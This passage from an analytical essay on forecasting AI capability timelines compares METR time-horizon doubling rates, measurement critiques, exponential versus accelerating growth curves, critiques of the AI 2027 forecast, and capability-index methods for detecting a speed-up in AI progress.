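All three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The evidence of a speed-up is therefore strong for the kind of task in METR's suite, but much weaker for a threshold that depends on research judgement.

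A one-off jump in level also affects a projection very differently from a lasting change in slope. Suppose horizons always double every 131 days, but reasoning models add one extra doubling halfway through a two-year fit window. A line fitted across the jump would give a doubling time of about 103 days. A jump of 1.75 doublings would give 89 days, the same as METR's fit from 2024 onward, even though the underlying pace had not changed.

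The jump probably doesn't fully explain the faster doubling. Epoch found a steeper slope among reasoning models, and a line through five leading models from 2025, all released after the jump, gives a doubling time of 118 days. Still, the jump may explain part of the faster doubling, which is a good reason to doubt that the 89-day doubling time will hold for the next several years.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its November review of Anthropic, cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, those years are a low baseline, and part of the later acceleration is a return to normal.

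### Noise in a single reading

METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made the speed-up look dramatic. It put the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which METR's statistical correction in March lowered to about 12, with an interval from 5 to 66. The running example's 131-day line predicted 7.8 hours for the model's release date, so the first estimate was nearly four months ahead of the line and the corrected one was 81 days ahead. The interval runs from 85 days behind the line to more than a year ahead of it.

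Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's original 14.5-hour result to something like 8 or 20 hours. The model would have been almost exactly on the 131-day line at 8 hours and about six months ahead of it at 20.

Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons showed less of a recent speed-up than the 50% horizons. One pointed out that Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. Another saw stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3. A third took the difference between the charts as evidence that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, and someone replied that some METR staff agreed.

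That interpretation lasted about three months. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview, 61 days later, had one of 3 to 4 hours. That is 1.4 to 1.8 doublings, a pace far too fast to be sustained. These two measurements were at least as poor a basis for announcing a new acceleration as the February chart had been for announcing a slowdown.

The trend is firmer than these readings because errors that the models share mostly cancel. If the errors in two models' logarithmic horizons each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the error in the growth between them has a standard deviation of:

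σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If σ is one doubling and the errors in the two models' estimates are uncorrelated, the estimated growth between the models has a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings. A correlation of 0.8 between the errors reduces this to 0.6 doublings.

An error that grows with task length does not cancel out, because it affects newer models more than older ones. The most serious arguments that ability did not speed up are about such errors.

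### Did ability grow faster?

Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise rapidly through that range with little gain in ability, which would exaggerate its progress.

Nguyen and Fithian model the probability p that an AI system succeeds at a task as:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − β × f(log₂ human time)

METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined segments that can level off but never turns downward. They used the same curve for all 26 AI systems because they took it to describe the tasks rather than any particular system.

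To test the curve, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the results on the families left out. The spline was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the spline and the straight line gave nearly the same success curves.

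The simplest way to bound the effect is to assume that going from 2 to 30 minutes required no gain in ability. There were six doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, averaging 93 days each, and about 2.6 of them were below 30 minutes. Leaving those out and spreading the whole period over the other 3.4 gives 164 days per doubling.

The same correction slightly slows the estimated growth in the earlier period. If growth beyond 2 minutes required no underlying progress, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 rises from about 222 days to about 252. The later pace was 2.4 times the earlier one before the correction and is 1.5 times after it. Even on this extreme assumption, the easy stretch explains only about half of the speed-up in proportional terms.

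Looking at successive record-setters gives a more direct test, though each figure in the table depends on just two readings and is very noisy.

| Models | Change in 50% horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3.5 to about 5 minutes | about 830 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | about 5 to 119 minutes | 74 |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 119 to 320 minutes | 156 |
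| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 320 to about 960 minutes | 85 |

The horizon grew fastest across the range where longer tasks are supposedly barely harder, as the argument predicts, but its slowest growth was also in that range. If 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones, even a small gain in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-4o should have lengthened the horizon a lot, but it grew by less than half in 14 months. More likely, the ability METR measures hardly improved in that period and then improved quickly.

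From o3 to Mythos Preview, the time horizon doubled about three times in 356 days, or once every 118 days. That is nearly twice the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The easier range below 30 minutes didn't contribute to this faster pace, because every model from o3 onward has a horizon well above 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also report a result suggesting that the flat stretch did little to distort METR's chart. They took each system's estimated ability, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to match METR's logarithmic horizons as closely as possible. The match had an R² of 0.996 (1 would be exact) and was closer than the match with their own corrected horizons. METR's method forces a straight line through the flat stretch, so its horizons follow ability across the whole suite and don't jump when a model reaches 2 minutes.

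This weakens the argument that 131 days is too short because of the models' earlier easy doublings. METR's published horizons mostly don't include those doublings. Even with an R² of 0.996, the typical mismatch is a quarter of a doubling if the logarithmic horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings. Mismatches of that size in opposite directions for GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 would change the doubling time between them by about 9 percent.

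Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the 30-hour limit of the current tasks. The running example's target of 167 hours is far beyond that limit.

A second argument concerns how METR assembled its task suite. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares METR's horizons with the plain share of tasks each model completes. The two are closely related, and each rise of six percentage points in the share corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The share starts to rise faster over time at about 25 percent, roughly where the collection of very short tasks ends and HCAST's longer ones begin.

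Lewis thinks the join could have produced the bend. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed, so a small gain in reliability on each step becomes a much larger gain on the whole task. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95 to 97 percent, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 36 to 54 percent. A model that improved at a steady rate would then seem to improve faster as it moved on to the longer tasks.

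The ECI might have a similar join between older and newer benchmarks. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, and Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. In that case, the ECI and METR's horizons aren't independent evidence of acceleration, since both switched to reasoning tests at about the time companies began releasing reasoning models. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that had no such switch and separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration.

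Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may separate models better while the index still measures the models correctly. Epoch also offers a competing explanation for the WeirdML result, and one year of early data is too little to choose between the two explanations.

The two measurement arguments have opposite implications for forecasts. If easy doublings between 2 and 30 minutes inflated the trend, the doubling time since 2023 is too short, and later growth should be slower. If the join between task collections caused the bend, the slow early growth reflects the short tasks, and growth on the longer tasks is the better guide to a one-month target. A forecaster persuaded by Lewis that ability never accelerated should therefore still prefer a recent fit window to the one that starts in 2019.

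Lewis also doubts that "did ability speed up?" has an exact answer, because nobody has a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability. Stretching the scale unevenly can turn a bend into a straight line without changing the order of any models. If minutes of human time were the right scale, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes in METR's later data) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. But projecting when models will reach a 167-hour horizon doesn't require settling the question, because the projection depends only on the future path of the horizon.

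### Will the faster rate last?

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the release of TH1.1, makes the best-developed case that the fast growth is temporary. It estimates that horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months and attributes this mainly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning. A company can increase reinforcement learning tenfold at little cost while it is a tiny part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

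Reinforcement learning could quickly run out of room to grow by taking a larger share of training compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose it starts at 1 percent of the total and grows a hundredfold a year, while the total grows 3.5-fold a year. Reinforcement learning would reach half of the total after 14 months, and its further growth would have to come mostly from increasing the total.

The post predicts that progress will slow during 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027, though its chart shows the return complete by the end of 2026. It mentions Toby Ord's view that the faster doubling came mainly from computing power spent while models work on an answer, which would also imply a return to the slower pace. Either way, the gains from the faster period would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling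 every seven months.

The opposing view is that reasoning models began a period of faster doubling that will continue. Epoch AI's pair of lines fits this view, although Epoch AI doesn't claim to know how long the steeper trend will last. Curves that predicted the past two years well can't show whether a company is about to run out of cheap ways to scale reinforcement learning.

Two later pieces of evidence offer this view some support. *CurveShift* (2026) used METR's results and two sets of coding results to test whether a past transition had changed how models' success varies between easy and hard tasks. It found that the effect on hard tasks was a continuing trend within the data rather than a single step, which fits poorly with a theory that attributes everything to one jump. After its review of Anthropic, METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data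 over the next 12 months. However, Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion.

The table shows what each view implies, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. In the middle column, the rate of doubling falls steadily to one every seven months at the end of 2026.

| Date | Still doubling every 3.5 months | Gradual slowdown in 2026 | Immediate return to 7 months |
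|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 12.8 hours | 11.9 hours | 8.2 hours |
| End of 2026 | 73 hours | 38 hours | 20 hours |
| End of 2027 | 785 hours | 125 hours | 65 hours |

In April 2026, the time horizons projected under a lasting fast trend and a gradual slowdown would have differed by less than an hour, too little for any existing test suite to detect. By the end of 2026 they differ by a factor of about two, which is no larger than the uncertainty METR often reports for a single model. The difference becomes hard to miss only in 2027, when it grows to a factor of six. That is late for a company planning its safeguards, because the one-month horizon arrives in early May 2027 if the fast rate lasts and at the end of March 2028 if it gradually fades.

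An unbroken trend wouldn't show that the reinforcement-learning boost had lasted. According to the post, AI tools might speed up research enough to push progress forward again. The boost could fade as that help grew, and the trend would stay straight for a different reason. A forecaster who expects this needs an argument about how much AI speeds up research, because the past slope isn't enough evidence by itself.

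### Checking the projections against Claude Mythos Preview

Projected from January 2026, the running example reaches a 16-hour horizon on 1 October with the fit window starting in 2019, 19 June with the one starting in 2023, and 13 April with the one starting in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours. That was six days earlier than the 2024 window's date, more than ten weeks earlier than the 2023 window's, and almost six months earlier than the 2019 window's.

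Using METR's later figure of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 delays the three projected dates by 11 to 25 days, so Mythos looks slightly further ahead of them. With either figure, the Mythos result seems to favour the fastest trend.

This is only weak support, however. METR had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and the Mythos reading is right at the suite's 16-hour limit. Results at that limit can show that a model is very strong, but can barely distinguish 16 hours from 30. A single record-setting model can also be ahead of the trend by luck, or because one company had an unusually good year.

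The 16-hour reading can settle little about which window is best. The trends from the 2019, 2023 and 2024 windows predicted horizons of 8.6, 10.8 and 15.1 hours for 7 April. If the reading's 95 percent interval is a factor of two in either direction, and errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the reading is about five times as probable under the 2024 window as under the 2019 window, and about twice as probable as under the 2023 window. If the interval is as wide as Opus 4.6's, those ratios fall to 1.5 and 1.2, and the reading hardly favours any of the three.

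Mythos also looks less exceptional on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, so a few lucky results on long tasks can't move it much. Marcus cites a chart by Ramez Naam in which the model is not far off the existing ECI trend. This could mean that Mythos was especially good at software tasks, or that METR's reading was too high.

Readings from later in the year are more useful, but they don't all agree. TH2, which uses longer tasks, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is between the results of the 2023 and 2024 windows and shows no return to seven months. Todd's index-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam describes, fits a slower path. The gradual slowdown would have produced a horizon of about 32 hours by mid-November, while doubling every 3.5 months would have produced about 54. TH2 deserves more weight on the pace of growth in software tasks because it measures horizons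 directly.

Unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump at Mythos. thezvi concedes that the public models alone are consistent with such a jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's newer internal models rule it out. Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This evidence comes from one company and an index of easily checked tasks, but it doesn't depend on METR's 16-hour ceiling.

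An immediate return to seven-month doubling in 2026 now looks unlikely, though a gradual slowdown is still plausible. The 131-day doubling time from the 2023 window remains a sensible central choice for the January projection, with more allowance for earlier dates than for the later ones implied by the trend since 2019.

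## Choosing an exponential or an accelerating curve

The running example has so far assumed that every doubling takes 131 days. Some forecasters instead expect each doubling to be quicker than the last. If each one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the one-month horizon arrives on 12 May 2027 rather than 6 September, and a one-year horizon arrives 11 months earlier. Others expect growth to slow down. The measurements so far are enough to rule out some extreme curves but not to choose among the moderate ones.

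### The formulas

In each formula, H₀ is the starting horizon, T is the length of the first doubling, and t is the time since the starting model's release. The exponential curve is:

horizon = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ T)

This can become very large, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that each doubling takes a fraction c less time than the one before. The second doubling takes T × (1 − c), the third takes T × (1 − c)², and so on. Adding these up gives:

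time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − c)^n) ÷ c

As n grows, (1 − c)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T ÷ c. Infinitely many doublings fit within that time, so the projected horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. With c at 10 percent, this happens after ten times the first doubling time. In the running example, that is after 1,310 days, on 26 June 2029.

Solving for the horizon gives:

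horizon = H₀ ÷ (1 − c × t ÷ T)^k, where k = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − c)

For a 10 percent cut, k is 6.58.

The simplest case of hyperbolic growth is:

horizon = H₀ ÷ (1 − t ÷ t*)

At time t*, the divisor reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon has doubled by t*/2 and quadrupled by 3t*/4, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the same accelerating curve with c = 50% and k = 1.

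*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In the running example, halving the doubling time after each doubling would have produced an infinite horizon on 13 August 2026, which did not happen.

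Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord shows that if a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, its logarithm grows exponentially, but A is finite on every date. "Superexponential" therefore describes many different curves, and a forecaster who uses the word still has to specify which one.

### How far the curve moves the date

The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and assumes that the first doubling takes 131 days. The last row is a horizon of 125 working years, a level that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used for an AI that can automate coding.

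| Target horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | December 2026 | November 2026 | 1 month |
| One month | September 2027 | May 2027 | 4 months |
| One year | December 2028 | January 2028 | 11 months |
| 125 years | June 2031 | October 2028 | 32 months |

For the nearer targets, the gap between the two curves' projected dates grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings needed. A one-year horizon needs 1.7 times as many doublings as a one-month horizon, and its gap is 2.9 times as large. The choice of curve therefore changes the projected date only slightly for a target just beyond the data, but by a lot for one far beyond it.

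The size of the cut matters too, and there is little evidence for any particular value.

| Cut per doubling | One month | One year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 2027 | December 2028 | never |
| 5 percent | July 2027 | June 2028 | January 2033 |
| 10 percent | May 2027 | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| 15 percent | March 2027 | September 2027 | April 2028 |

In METR's measurements, time horizons doubled every 222 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 118 days from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview. If the doubling time shrank steadily between those two periods, these figures suggest that each doubling was about 6 percent shorter than the last. But a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived would also explain both figures, and would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

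### What past measurements can decide

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of 12 leading models released since 2019. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), while a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola fitted poorly.

A simple hyperbola fails because it requires each doubling to take half as long as the one before. There were nearly twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3, so the twelfth would have taken about a two-thousandth as long as the first. If each doubling had instead taken 10 percent less time than the one before, the twelfth would have taken 31 percent as long as the first, which is much harder to distinguish from a constant doubling time in noisy data. METR's comparison is therefore evidence against explosive curves but provides little evidence about mild acceleration.

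Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves, including a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. They decided against these curves because they thought that, with only 12 models, extra parameters would be more likely to fit the noise than to improve the forecast.

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss did fit the more flexible curves. He tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time:

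- linear, which makes the horizon grow exponentially
- quadratic, which makes it accelerate
- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-curve that levels off

All four models fitted METR's TH1.1 data about equally well. The table lists their dates for a 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true date with 95% probability if the model is right).

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
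|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either target. Among the other three curves, the central dates differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty in how long tasks take humans.

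Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his initial assumption. METR's measurements therefore contain almost no information about the date, and any forecast of it must rest on something else.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer series and found their scores were still close. None fitted the well-known 2024 bend closely, and he doubted that including such old AI models helps a forecast much.

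### Why a better fit can give a worse forecast

Curves that nearly coincide over the past can diverge quickly afterwards. Suppose a fit window contains six doublings that took 131 days on average, and we fit it with an exponential curve and an accelerating curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the two curves agree at both ends of the window, they differ by at most a factor of 1.4 in between. That is less than METR's uncertainty about a single model, which is often a factor of two. But the next doubling takes 131 days on the exponential curve and 89 days on the accelerating one, which reaches the one-month horizon in November 2026.

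The May 2027 date assumes that doubling times start to shorten only after Opus 4.5. If each doubling had already been 10 percent shorter than the last throughout the fit window, the best model should have reached 167 hours by now. Todd's index-based estimate is 30 to 40 hours, which counts against shortening throughout the window but not against shortening that starts after Opus 4.5. The later start predicts about 50 hours for early December 2026, compared with 39 on the exponential curve.

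A published S-curve shows how badly a close fit can mislead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted this formula to METR's horizons for 15 leading models:

horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (t − midpoint)))

The parameter s sets how steep the S-shaped curve is. The time horizon grows almost exponentially at first, then its growth slows after the midpoint and the curve levels off at the ceiling. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

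An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint. The leading models on either side of that point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes on the original suite, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. This curve had the smallest error on past models, but it failed that same month, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to be far above the ceiling. Even the lower end of the interval Lee reports was 5 hours.

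Measuring the errors in minutes was part of the problem, because it makes the fit mostly follow the last few models. A 50% error for GPT-4 is only a couple of minutes, while a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes. METR's fit uses logarithms, so it gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and offer their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

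Testing curves on models left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did, is a better guide to choosing between them. But a test of predictions six months ahead can't show which curve will work three years ahead, when there may be a new training method or a shortage of chips.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

An AI that could do every task human experts can, however long, with at least 50% success would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-term trend will have been faster than exponential.

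The argument is valid, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double every 131 days until it reached several years and only then accelerate, in which case the one-month date wouldn't change. The argument also assumes that such an AI is coming, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

Another argument for an accelerating curve is that extending an already long task may require few new skills. Someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a twelve-month one, while someone who can fix a bug in an hour may have no idea how to plan a week's work. If AI is similar, steady gains in ability will produce ever larger gains in horizon.

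The choice between an exponential and an accelerating curve depends on how quickly tasks get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian have no data. Horizons will accelerate if their difficulty curve flattens there and slow down if it steepens. Results on TH2's longer tasks could provide some evidence if METR has reliable human times for them.

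The third argument is that AI will speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. There are signs of this already, including METR's November estimate, reported by thezvi, that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

This argument supports an accelerating curve, but not necessarily one that goes to infinity. Ord points out that each trip around the feedback loop, in which one AI system helps build the next, takes time. If that time can't fall below some minimum, such as the length of a training run, only a finite number of trips fit before any date, so ability can grow faster than exponentially but can't become infinite.

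Ord's limit applies to ability, though, and an AI can have an infinite time horizon without infinite ability. Its success rate only has to stay at or above 50 percent however long the tasks get. Ord's result is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of unlimited intelligence by a certain date, but a much weaker reason to reject an accelerating curve for horizons.

### Horizons measured against human success

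METR requires the same success rate at every task length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. If only 40% of experts can complete a month-long project, a model that succeeds 40% of the time has matched them, even though its 50% horizon is shorter than a month.

A human-relative horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human rate. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of success is p − q × log₂(length) for the model and pₕ − qₕ × log₂(length) for people. The two are equal when:

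log₂(length) = (p − pₕ) ÷ (q − qₕ)

A model may beat people on short tasks (p > pₕ) while its performance declines faster than theirs as tasks get longer (q > qₕ). As the model gets better at long tasks, q falls towards qₕ, the divisor approaches zero, and the human-relative horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. This is why some forecasters expect human-relative horizons to grow hyperbolically even if METR's fixed-rate horizons stay exponential.

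Comparing AI with people makes sense for a threshold about replacing researchers, since the people being replaced don't always succeed either, but the resulting estimates are extremely unstable. One calculation gave Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Assuming that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks reduced that horizon to 36 minutes.

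When an estimate is divided by a small difference between two noisy slopes, small errors in the slopes can change the result greatly. METR found that models' separate slopes are mostly noise, which makes the problem worse. METR also told its baseliners to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, so their failure rate partly reflects those instructions rather than the limits of their skill.

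The projected date for matching people was steadier, moving only from early to late 2026 if people are assumed to be better motivated. Even so, a human-relative forecast needs its own target and measurements. The running example is a forecast of the date when a model will succeed at half of month-long tasks, and hyperbolic growth on the human-relative scale doesn't change that date.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

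The computing power used to train the most impressive models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, according to Kwa and colleagues. They doubted that companies could achieve many more tenfold increases within five years, although better algorithms could make up for part of a shortfall.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this concern into a model. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore hurts twice. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies:

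future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

One test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms are nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in horizons within these groups, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each language model used its training compute. The paper describes this result as consistent with its theory but not decisive, because the evidence comes from only two families and the line seems to bend down slightly at the top.

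OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Using this projection moved the expected date of a one-month horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date at 80 percent success by seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period.

At 131 days per doubling, the running example reaches a one-month horizon in September 2027, before the projected slowdown. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, that date wouldn't change, but the one-year date would move from December 2028 to December 2029.

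The model also leaves out the main argument for acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so adding AI researchers can't speed it up. They say explicitly that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI software without more hardware. Their dates are best read as projections for the case where compute is the bottleneck.

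Ge and colleagues propose another way progress could slow. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for its reasoning. A product of several S-curves can look like steady exponential growth as long as a new curve takes off when the last one flattens, but growth stops if no new breakthrough arrives to start the next curve.

In their fit, basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The November results from Kinniment and colleagues show no levelling. The general idea could still be right, but it isn't much use for dating a threshold without a way to predict the next breakthrough.

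For a one-month target, the exponential curve is a sensible central choice in January 2026. It has the best record over six years, a 10 percent acceleration changes the date by only four months, and the projected compute slowdown comes too late to affect the date. For a one-year target, the same alternatives give dates from January 2028 to December 2029, so publishing only the exponential date would hide most of the disagreement.

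### The AI 2027 curve and its critics

The 10 percent figure comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. An accompanying technical forecast estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecast gave an exponential curve and an accelerating curve roughly 40 percent probability each. The accelerating curve started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months and each later doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

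In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal criticizes the forecast's accelerating curve in detail. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon is, and it gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030. One reader reran the forecast with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

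The accelerating curve also makes the projected date less sensitive to the target horizon. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, thought that a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon, while the other, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that a month and a half would be enough. These targets differ by a factor of 80. They are 28 months apart with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but less than 8 months apart on the accelerating curve. The date on that curve depends mostly on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which the original forecast fixed at exactly 10 percent, with no uncertainty.

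titotal also disputes the reasons for acceleration. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But if older models waited longer for release, they were really finished earlier than the chart shows, so true progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to drop this argument.

Contrary to one argument for an accelerating curve, titotal suspects that longer tasks need many new skills. An amateur with tutorials can often get through a week-long job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience, and there is far less training material for it. The recent speed-up is also weak evidence for an accelerating curve, because a one-off boost or a switch to a faster exponential would explain it equally well.

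In their reply, the forecasters defended publishing an imperfect model, saying it showed readers where their dates came from and gave critics something specific to criticize. They still considered accelerating growth plausible, and Lifland's updated version added uncertainty about the size of the cut. titotal wants either a strong theoretical reason or a successful check against existing data before anyone bases decisions on a model, and found neither here. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match with the past.

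Leaving out the uncertainty was a flaw, and adding it was the right fix, but the past data are too weak to rule out the accelerating curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Someone replied that this was strong evidence against the accelerating curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025 on the published chart. The charted curve did rise too fast, since Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only about 42 minutes in late November.

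The formula alone projects slower progress than the chart, perhaps because the forecast also adjusted for AI's help with research. The table starts the formula from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Measured 80% horizon | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | Constant 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 34 minutes |
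| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 42 minutes | 65 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 70 minutes | 102 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 to 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 hours |

The first three models were behind both curves, and Mythos was ahead of both. None of these measurements can distinguish the curves, which differ by less than a third even in April 2026. The OpenAI data that Naam compares with the AI 2027 curve cover only four months, so they can't distinguish the curves either. The gap between the curves grows to a factor of about three by the end of 2026 and about 60 by the end of 2027.

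## Projecting thresholds defined as a speed-up in AI progress

Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" route is defined by the pace of progress, so it has no corresponding target horizon. The company reaches it by making as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. To judge this, a forecaster has to compare the current slope of progress with the earlier one. If the ratio between them is close to 2, a modest change of method can determine whether the threshold appears to have been crossed. In November 2026, METR estimated the ratio for Anthropic's models at 1.9.

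### How a capability index measures pace

METR's figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as Moss did with METR's tasks. In Epoch's version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness, s, and each model has a single ability, which is its index score. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The fitting procedure searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Two models can therefore be compared without taking the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests, and the scale can continue when an old benchmark becomes too easy.

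To compare the pace before and after a break, the forecaster fits a line that bends on the break date:

index = a + b × time + d × (time since the break, or zero before it)

The earlier slope is b and the later one is b + d, so the ratio is (b + d) ÷ b. Index points have no natural unit, but the unit cancels in the ratio.

Anthropic's line through the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Doubling that pace would give 27.2 points a year and a 1.9-fold speed-up would give 25.8, a difference of 1.4 points after a full year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the error bars. Distinguishing a 1.9-fold speed-up from a doubling therefore requires detecting a difference not much larger than the noise in one model's score.

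### Why the fit window decides the verdict

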